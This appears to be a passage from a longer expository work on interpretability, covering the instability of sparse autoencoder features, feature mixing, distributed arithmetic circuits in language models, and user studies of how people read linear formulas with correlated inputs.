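A probe looks for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find concepts without being told what to look for. It re-expresses a set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands:

activations ≈ constant + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

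A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths of the features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and its decoder contains their directions. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error while keeping few features active. One version penalizes the sum of the strengths, as the lasso penalizes coefficients. Another, called TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Unlike the lasso, which selects from inputs that a researcher supplies, a sparse autoencoder also has to learn the inputs, which leaves more room for different solutions.

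Many researchers hoped that the dictionary would list the features that a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Since the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

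For the small language model Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, 42 percent of features were shared between runs, compared with 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that another run would find it.

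Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features to be more reproducible. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These figures may be higher partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test was looser, comparing only decoder directions. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

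The unstable features resemble near-duplicate inputs, where the data determine the sum of two coefficients but not how to divide it. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated activations with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The unstable features in GPT-2 also occupy largely the same region from one run to another. But this region takes up about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable features, so it is far less confined than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers every unstable feature.

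Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With a lasso-style penalty and about 62 active features, only 0.3 percent of features were unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for a TopK autoencoder with 64. Paulo and Belrose also found the lasso-style version more stable. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the TopK setting, but it leveled off at about 8 percent, even with ten billion training tokens.

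Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct a network's activations well with much less data than they need to learn stable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK-type autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and nearly as good with 25 million. But only 2 percent of the features strictly matched the reference dictionary at 5 million tokens, 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B showed the same tendency. The breast cancer signatures likewise combined stable predictions with unstable lists. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries will eventually agree if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the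 order of the features. Nobody can assume that the best solution is unique, and collecting more data does not make it unique.

### How correlated features become mixed

Even a feature that recurs in every run may be a mixture. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that a dictionary with too few features will blend correlated ones. Their simplest simulation has two true features but an autoencoder with room for only one.

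| When feature 2 is present | What the single learned direction contains |
|---|---|
| 20 percent of the time, regardless of feature 1 | feature 1 only |
| 20 percent of the time with feature 1, never without it | feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| 10 percent of the time with feature 1, 20 percent without it | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The omitted-variable formula predicts these signs from the slope in a regression of the missing feature on the one that stays. That slope is the difference between the two percentages in each row, which is 0, +0.2 and −0.1 in order. The match is not exact because an autoencoder also limits how many features are active. When the correlation was positive but weak, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing.

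In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues tested indirectly whether existing features had absorbed parts of missing ones. If they had, they should lose those parts once the missing features are added to the dictionary. The researchers added 64 features to autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, continued the training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. The movement was greatest in dictionaries of about 4,000 features or fewer. It shrank as the dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 features.

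In one test, researchers added a single feature, which turned out to be active on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. It changed because a related feature was added, just as a regression coefficient can change when a related input is added to the formula.

In the simulations where correlated features could each occur alone, a dictionary with room for both recovered them correctly, which suggests using larger dictionaries. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less with each other when trained from different random seeds. Chanin and colleagues also point out that larger dictionaries are more prone to a different fault, which arises when one feature never occurs without another, as in the second row of the table. The more specific feature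 then replaces the general one in some cases. For example, a feature for American cities might fail to respond to Detroit because a separate Detroit feature responds instead.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A network can also spread a computation over so many neurons that no short list of them explains it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". None of these language models had special training in arithmetic.

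They first looked for the components that matter by replacing one component's activation with its value from a different arithmetic prompt and recording how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, these components were a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the neurons in the middle and late layers. When they set everything else to its average activation, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, as measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5 percent of the neurons there, were enough for high performance on any one of the four operations.

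They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a recognizable rule, or heuristic. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. They counted a match when the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the rule.

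Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. The model could still solve most of the problems because other heuristics still favored the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

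This mechanism is sparse as a share of the network, since it uses only 1.5 percent of the neurons, but its 3,200 small contributions are far more than anyone can keep in mind. Grouping them by heuristic makes the description much shorter, though Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the groups partly reflect their own choices. Other work describes addition in language models in terms of periodic functions, an account Nikankin and colleagues consider correct but partial. Their evidence that the models don't rely on a single rule for arithmetic is stronger than their evidence for these particular groups. They also studied models released between 2021 and 2024 that treat a number such as 226 as one token, so models that process digits separately may work differently.

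### Several explanations of one network

In a Rashomon set, the data don't single out one model. A related problem arises even when the model is fixed and all its weights are known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 that each computed the function perfectly on its own. The neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in an average of 536 ways that matched all the activations, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

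The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they altered those steps. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Slightly larger networks had many more explanations, but training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two subnetworks count as different if they differ by a single connection. But the two algorithms are still different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and the usual tests do not favor either. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behavior. They also concede that language models might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should demonstrate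 it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a subnetwork that could, on its own, choose which of two people mentioned in a sentence receives something. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and each chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model.

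Another result from the same paper makes it doubtful that GPT-2 normally runs two independent mechanisms. Removing either subnetwork leaves more than 90 percent of the other in place, yet GPT-2's accuracy falls to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or each subnetwork works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The experiment still shows that a subnetwork's ability to perform a task is poor evidence that it is the only explanation of how the model does so.

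### Behaviors that depend on a few neurons

Some behaviors do have short explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as what the capital of the country containing the Eiffel Tower is. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with the values they take when the question covers only the first step. The model then ranked the intermediate answer (such as "France") above the final one ("Paris") for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

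Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference. The subsets' effects were close to additive, so a linear formula with one coefficient per neuron described them fairly well. But the smallest sufficient set was often not the only one. Two sets with no neurons in common could each change the preference in 3 of the 10 successful cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions.

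The way a researcher switches neurons off also affects the result. In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 percent. Replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly vary between questions. Setting them to zero gives the later layers a state they do not normally receive, much as shuffling an input can create impossible combinations such as pregnant men. A researcher who only set the neurons to zero might conclude that they store facts about particular capitals.

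A direction may be more consistent than the list of components that produce or use it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that even rewording the prompts for a single task can lead researchers to different subnetworks. But it also cites Ferrando and Costa-jussà's work on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. The components are very similar in English and Spanish, and in both languages they rely on the same direction, which represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

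## What people can grasp of a formula with many terms

Whether an engineer would find 12 neurons manageable and 3,200 hopeless has to be tested. Researchers have measured whether people can predict a model's output, notice its mistakes, and explain how it works, and whether they would be willing to use it. The results often differ from one measure to another. For example, people can find a formula's output easy to predict and still miss its errors, or prefer a formula that predicts badly.

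Researchers still often judge interpretability from the formula alone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, treats linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight "directly indicate contribution". But readers who know the subject may still find those signs baffling.

### A formula for baseball salaries

Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, predicted the 1992 salaries of 270 professional baseball players from their performance in 1991. Ordinary least squares produced this formula, in thousands of dollars:

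salary = −180 + 10 × runs + 5 × hits + 0.9 × on-base percentage + 15 × home runs + 14 × runs batted in − 0.8 × batting average − 18 × doubles − 39 × triples

A double is better than a single because it takes the batter to second base. Yet a single adds $5,000 to the prediction through the hits term, while a double adds the same $5,000 as a hit and subtracts $18,000 through the doubles term, for a net change of −$13,000. The negative sign on doubles is less strange given that the formula compares players with equal runs and runs batted in, which are probably the main reason doubles are worth anything.

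Pazzani and Bay ran ordinary regression on six datasets and counted a reversal whenever a coefficient's sign differed from the sign its input has on its own. Every dataset produced at least one reversal, and one about dementia produced seven. In a formula for the quality of computer science departments, for example, more publications per faculty member lowered the predicted quality.

Researchers have tried several remedies for coefficients that reverse sign. Sign-constrained regression minimizes the squared error without letting any coefficient reverse sign, which often means setting a coefficient to zero. Another method fits a separate formula to each input and averages the predictions. Stepwise regression adds inputs one at a time as long as each significantly improves the fit, and it also has a sign-constrained version.

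Forty-seven students who knew baseball then imagined they were a player's agent. They rated 15 formulas, three from each method, on how willing they would be to use them for a rough salary estimate, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (very).

| Method | Inputs used | Sign reversals | R-squared | Squared error on new players, compared with ordinary regression | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 8 | 3 | 0.478 | – | −0.82 |
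| Sign-constrained regression | 6 | 0 | 0.472 | 2% lower | +0.60 |
| Averaged single-input formulas | 8 | 0 | 0.375 | 11% higher | +0.85 |
| Stepwise regression | 3 | 1 | 0.476 | 4% lower | −1.09 |
| Sign-constrained stepwise regression | 2 | 0 | 0.470 | 5% lower | −0.11 |

The students clearly preferred formulas without reversals, and ruling them out caused almost no loss of accuracy. It reduced the error on new cases in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, house prices, the error rose by 16 percent, so some of the reversed signs there were probably useful for prediction.

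The students gave their highest rating to the formulas that fit worst, although the gap between 0.85 and 0.60 could be due to chance. Pazzani and Bay see no reason to think that people could judge a formula's fit by looking at it. They attribute the poor fit to correlations among the inputs, but the averaging also contributes by keeping predictions too close to the mean salary. With two uncorrelated inputs, each coefficient is half as large as it should be, which reduces R-squared by a quarter. Scaling up all the coefficients by the same factor would improve the fit without changing any signs.

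Pazzani and Bay left open whether a formula could keep every correlated input, have sensible signs and still predict as well as ordinary regression. Ridge regression can come close. For the two inputs that correlate at 0.95, it removed the negative sign while barely lowering R-squared.

The two-input formula, which uses only runs and runs batted in, had the lowest error on new players, but the students rated it below the six-input formula. The difference in ratings is only just statistically significant, and the formulas also differed in their coefficients. Still, someone who knows that home runs matter may distrust a formula that leaves them out.

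People can also be willing to use a formula without understanding it. A coefficient's sign can be wrong even if it looks sensible because it matches the input's separate association with the outcome. In the invented flu data, for example, vaccinated people catch flu more often overall, so sign-constrained regression would set the vaccine's correct negative coefficient to zero.

Pazzani and Bay were thinking of lenders, who must tell applicants why they were rejected. Lenders still face this problem with newer methods. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP sometimes gives two correlated inputs scores with opposite signs, which makes a list of top inputs hard to trust. To address this, the paper cut the 25 highest-ranked inputs to 20 by dropping the lower-ranked input in correlated pairs. But it kept all of the top ten, even when they were highly correlated,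 because removing one often made predictions worse.

### Predicting a model, following it and correcting it

The best evidence on what people can do with visible coefficients comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear formula. The formula had either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

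The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others first guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than in the other groups, as calculated from the published test statistics. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the predictions exactly.

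Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. Their own price estimates were just as far from its predictions with two visible coefficients as with eight hidden ones, and the experiment was large enough to probably detect a difference of $50,000. Following the model would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants. People who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in it, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

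To test whether people could catch a mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both formulas add $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raise its predicted price by $700,000. People who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, though seeing it might be expected to make people object. The researchers looked for the reason in later experiments.

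| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | worse, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth, closer to US averages | worse, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | participants estimated every price before seeing the model | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | worse by about 0.4 without the warning, no clear effect with it |

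These results suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because people who could predict the inflated price had just written down a high number. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which did not ask people to guess the model's prediction.

Visible coefficients can help someone who is looking for errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartment after noticing the formula's large bathroom coefficient. They had time to look for cases where the formula would fail, while the participants were estimating one price after another.

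The comparison between two and eight inputs is harder to interpret. In the eight-input formula, the total number of rooms had a negative coefficient because it overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms, and this may have confused participants. But the researchers kept the coefficients of bathrooms and square footage the same in both formulas. An ordinary fit would probably have changed them, so participants did not see some of the usual effects of adding correlated inputs.

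Which explanation works best also depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that sparse explanations, which name few inputs, were best for predicting a model's output under time pressure. Without time pressure, faithful explanations, which match the model closely, did as well as sparse ones. Faithful explanations were also best for checking whether a model used a forbidden input, a task in which a sparse explanation can omit that input.

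Experiments with users are slow, so researchers often test explanations on software. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains two "agent" models to predict another model's output, one with explanations and one without. The difference in their scores measures how much the explanations help. With a similar test, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations based on interactions between spans of text raised the agent's score by up to 7.9 points.

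The substitution in the 2024 framework rests on evidence that such scores correlate with people's own ratings of how useful explanations are. That seems a weak basis for conclusions about long formulas. A program given all eight apartment coefficients would predict the model's outputs perfectly, but the people who were given them did worst. An agent's score shows whether an explanation contains useful information, but people may not be able to use it.

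### How many variables people can relate at once

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many variables people can handle at once, using problems that nobody can solve one variable at a time. Their 30 participants, academics and graduate students with experience of reading this kind of data, completed sentences describing what bar charts showed.

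The charts showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If that difference in strength also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, from four in a two-way interaction to 32 in a five-way one.

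Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and with five variables they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues conclude that people can relate at most about four variables at once. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants' confidence also fell as the problems became harder, and one typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

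A later study of the same kind of reasoning, *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, also gives four as the limit for young adults, compared with three for most five-year-olds. Psychologists still disagree about the capacity of working memory more generally. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares theories that put it at four and at seven units, both far below the 81 inputs a reader of the formula would face.

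People can use a linear formula with eight or more inputs because the inputs don't interact. A person can multiply one input by its coefficient, add the product to a running total, and forget the input and coefficient before moving on. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients, calls this segmentation, which means breaking a complex task into parts that people can process one after another. Segmentation lets someone with enough patience work through the 81-term superconductor formula on paper.

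People can also reduce the load by chunking, which means treating several variables as one. A driver reads speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time, but the dial alone doesn't show how speed would change if the same trip took longer. Similarly, a doctor can summarize 70 breast cancer genes as "how fast the cells divide", but that summary doesn't show what any single gene adds.

Segmentation makes a prediction easier to calculate, but it does not help much with interpreting a coefficient when the inputs are correlated. In the earlier three-input example, the coefficient of input 2 changed sign when input 1 was added and changed back when input 3 was added. To see why, a reader has to consider six correlations together, three among the inputs and three between the inputs and the outcome. The 81 superconductor inputs have 3,321 such correlations. Halford and colleagues did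 not test the task of interpreting coefficients, but it is more like their interaction problems than like adding up a column of numbers, because each coefficient's meaning depends on the other inputs.

People can also learn to combine clues without seeing a formula. In the first apartment experiment, participants without a model practiced on ten apartments and saw the actual prices. They later estimated the prices of ordinary apartments less accurately than people with any version of the model, but they did better on an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model had overpriced. Ten examples are very few for learning to weigh eight clues, but experienced judges have trouble too. In the studies that Dawes collected, formulas with equal weights predicted more accurately than the average judge.

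Rules with only two terms seem easy to learn. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. People who had seen the model's two coefficients with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the prediction. They had apparently started using those coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, to make their own estimates.

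### Economists reading a regression with one input

Even a formula with a single input can mislead experts. For *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth surveyed 257 academic economists about the results of one regression. An earlier version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the details. The economists saw the coefficient, its standard error and R-squared, presented as journals normally present them. The coefficient was about 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067, and R-squared was 0.50.

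In one question, the economists had to say how large the input must be for a person to have a 95 percent chance of a positive outcome. When R-squared is 0.50, the unexplained part of the outcome varies as much as the explained part, so the predicted outcome must be well above zero. The input must be about 1.6 of its standard deviations above the level at which the prediction is zero. But 72 percent of the economists gave a small number, and most thought any small positive amount would do.

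In another question, the economists estimated the probability that a person whose input is 1 has an outcome above 0.936, the lower end of the coefficient's confidence interval. The correct answer is 51 percent, but 60 percent of the economists put it above 80 percent. They had confused how precisely the data determine the coefficient with how precisely the formula predicts an individual's outcome.

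Other economists saw a regression with an R-squared of 0.25. The input then has to be about 2.8 standard deviations above that level, but these economists gave almost the same answers. Adding a scatter plot and the typical size of the prediction errors helped somewhat, but about half still made the mistake. Economists who saw only the scatter plot were much more accurate and finished faster, though many complained that they didn't have enough information.

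Seniority and frequent use of regression made no difference to accuracy. Econometricians, financial economists and statisticians did better, with 51 to 64 percent answering correctly, compared with 35 percent overall. Only 9 percent of those invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for economists in general. The advantage of the scatter plot is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the survey assigned formats regardless of rank or field.

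Correlated inputs cannot explain these errors, because there was only one input. People can make the same errors with long formulas. For example, the evidence for the genetic variants associated with height is strong because the sample was enormous, but a typical variant accounts for almost none of the variance in height. Someone who looked only at the variants' statistical significance could badly overestimate how much each one helps predict a person's height.

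### Studies with correlated inputs

Few user studies have looked directly at correlated inputs. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Two of its inputs, "Education" and "EducationNum", contained the same information, so each looked less important than education really was. The participants could use either SHAP or the plots of an additive model, with a separate curve for each input. Only three participants noticed the problem, although the researchers had asked them how each of these inputs related to income.

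Eleven people are too few for a reliable percentage. But Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, and concluded from both studies that data scientists trust such tools too much. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many were inclined to deploy the model even after noticing something suspicious, and some were willing to do so when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced participants did this less often.

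*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the data scientists with a program trained to detect the duplicated input. It also varied how much of the data contained the duplication, which the original user study had not done. With SHAP scores, the program was right 75 percent of the time when 10 percent of the data contained the duplication, and almost always right when 90 percent did. With LIME, its accuracy stayed close to chance at every level. SHAP scores therefore contain enough information for a trained program to detect the duplication, but most of Kaur's participants did not find it with the tools they had.

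More expertise may not solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore Titanic passenger data with SHAP and then answer ten questions about the data and the model. Novices got 81 percent right and experts 74 percent, a gap that could easily be chance with so few people. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The experts had skimmed the plots to check their hypotheses, while the novices had studied them more thoroughly.

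Naqvi and colleagues also had to discard their first round of recruits. Most of them knew much less than expected from their screening test scores and were using generative AI during the sessions. Online studies that don't check for AI use may measure an AI system's understanding rather than the participants'.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of the correlation between them. The baseball formulas differed in signs, length and accuracy at once. The apartment study changed the number of inputs but not how strongly they were correlated, and Kaur and colleagues used a single pair of duplicates. We therefore don't know how much of people's difficulty with long formulas comes from the length and how much from coefficients that make no sense on their own.

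An experiment could separate the two by writing the same formula in different ways. Suppose a truck's fuel use depends on its weights as follows:

3 × loaded weight − 1 × empty weight

Since the loaded weight is the cargo weight plus the empty weight, this equals

3 × cargo weight + 2 × empty weight

A formula for truck fuel use can include either loaded and empty weight or cargo and empty weight. In a fleet where big and small trucks carry similar loads, loaded and empty weight are correlated, but cargo and empty weight are not. Both versions have two terms and give every truck the same prediction, but only the loaded-weight version gives empty weight a puzzling negative sign. If people who saw that version were worse at predicting fuel use or explaining the formula, length could not be the reason. Adding the same unrelated inputs to both versions, such as tire pressure and route steepness,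 would then show the effect of length.

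## Whether such formulas are uninterpretable: the argument and its objections

The case against interpreting formulas with many correlated inputs comes down to a short argument:

1. To interpret a formula is to give each of its terms a meaning.
2. When the inputs are correlated, the meaning of each term depends on all the other inputs.
3. When no input dominates, no short summary is faithful to the formula.
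4. Nobody can hold all the terms in mind at once.
5. Therefore, nobody can interpret the formula.

The argument is that a reader could understand such a formula only one term at a time, from a summary, or all at once, and that none of these is possible. Critics have an answer on each point, although some of their answers concede a good deal.

### Meaning that belongs to groups of inputs

Le and Clarke (2020), in *In praise of partially interpretable predictors*, call a model interpretable only if each component corresponds to a possible mechanism that experts have not already ruled out. But the meaningful parts of a formula can be larger than a single term. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, mention models that include a person's age in both years and days. Suppose one such formula adds 2 points per year of age and nothing per day, while another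 adds 367 points per year and subtracts 1 per day. With 365 days in a year, both give everyone the same prediction. The 367 and the −1 mean little separately, but together they mean that the prediction rises by 2 points per year of age.

The same holds for inputs that are only close to being duplicates. The two inputs that correlate at 0.95 had coefficients of 0.66 and −0.14 in one sample. With 100 cases, the estimates are:

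| Quantity | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of input 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 to 1.19 |
| Coefficient of input 2 | −0.14 | −0.68 to 0.39 |
| Sum of the two coefficients | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.68 |

The data determine the sum of the two coefficients fairly well, but hardly determine either one alone. The sum also has a plain meaning. It is the change in the prediction when both inputs, which usually move together, rise by one standard deviation. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under small, reasonable changes to the data or the model. By that rule, an analyst may interpret the sum but not the separate coefficients.

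With more inputs, an analyst can form the groups from the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. The resulting combined quantities, called principal components, are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of each one stays the same when others enter or leave the formula, which seems to solve the problem.

Often, though, nobody can say what a component means. In the superconductor data, the largest component accounts for 39 percent of the total variance of the inputs, but it is a weighted sum of as many as 81 statistics about atomic mass, atomic radius and other properties. Physicists may have no name for such a mixture. The breast cancer genes are easier to interpret because many of them reflect cell division, a process biologists already knew about. The components also depend on which inputs the researchers recorded. If they add several near-copies of one input, the largest component shifts toward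 that input.

Keeping only the largest components can also discard the information that predicts the outcome. Suppose an analyst predicts the cargo weights of a fleet's trucks from their loaded and empty weights. If empty weight has a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, cargo weight has one of 1 tonne, and the two are unrelated, then loaded and empty weight correlate at 0.95. Once these two inputs are standardized, their sum accounts for 97 percent of their variance but only 3 percent of the variance in cargo weight. Their difference accounts for the remaining 97 percent of the variance in cargo weight, so an analyst who dropped this smaller component to simplify the formula would lose almost all ability to predict the cargo.

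Freiesleben and colleagues go further and give up on finding a meaning for each part. They argue that a whole model can represent something in the world even if none of its elements does. In one image-recognition network, for example, a single unit responds to bees, cat heads, and car bodies. They propose analyzing the model as a whole, for example by calculating its average prediction for cases that share a certain value of one input.

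For the two inputs that correlate at 0.8, the average prediction rises by 0.30 for each standard deviation of input 2, although the coefficient of input 2 is −0.28. This increase is only an association, like Haufe's patterns, and the analyst could have calculated it without the formula. Still, it shows that a formula can give a clear answer about an input whose coefficient is misleading.

### What depends on the choice of inputs

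The claim that a term's meaning depends on all the other inputs is ambiguous. In the St. Petersburg formula with both pollutants, the coefficient of −278 means that predicted disease cases fall by 278 for each additional unit of sulfur dioxide if carbon monoxide stays the same. This holds at every level of carbon monoxide because a linear formula has no interactions. But carbon monoxide does affect the coefficient that least squares gives sulfur dioxide, and what we can infer about disease from that coefficient.

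This is why Räz counts the dependence as a problem for learning about the world, not for understanding the formula. Räz borrows tests of understanding from philosophers of science: whether a person can work out how the output would change if the inputs changed, and whether they can anticipate the general pattern without calculating. Linear formulas do well on the first test because a person needs only the coefficients.

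The distinction is sound, but Räz concedes a great deal by deliberately setting aside whether the formula represents anything in the world. A reader can therefore fully understand the −278 without knowing whether sulfur dioxide is harmful, which is presumably what the residents of St. Petersburg want to know.

Understanding a formula is also less useful where its predictions are unreliable. In the example with near-duplicate inputs, the formulas from the two samples made opposite predictions for a case with one input high and the other low, so a reader could understand both formulas completely and have no reason to believe either prediction.

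Räz also agrees that a formula becomes less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, and that beyond some number a reader may lose all grasp of it. The size of the model, the curvature of each input's effect and the complexity of the interactions matter too. A long linear formula has many inputs and terms but no curvature or interactions, while a small decision tree has interactions but few terms. Räz doubts that a single scale could rank the two. On this view interpretability is a matter of degree, so the premises could show at most that long formulas are hard to interpret, not that nobody can interpret them.

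### Replacing a long formula with a short one

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that a summary of a complicated model cannot be completely faithful, since a summary that matched the model everywhere would be the model. A summary that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent. Rudin recommends looking instead for a model simple enough to need no summary, and calls it a myth that such a model must be less accurate.

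One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. According to Rudin, a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. Requiring so many items also makes data entry errors more likely. If clerks independently mistype 1 percent of the items, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error.

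Semenova and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models of a given kind that are almost as accurate as the best one. Suppose this share is 1 percent for a class of complex models. If the simple models were 500 random picks from that class, the chance that none was that accurate would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

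Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models are not picked at random. A more realistic version of their theorem assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors. They admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rougher test from the same line of research. An analyst trains several very different kinds of model, and if they all perform about equally well, a simple model may well match them.

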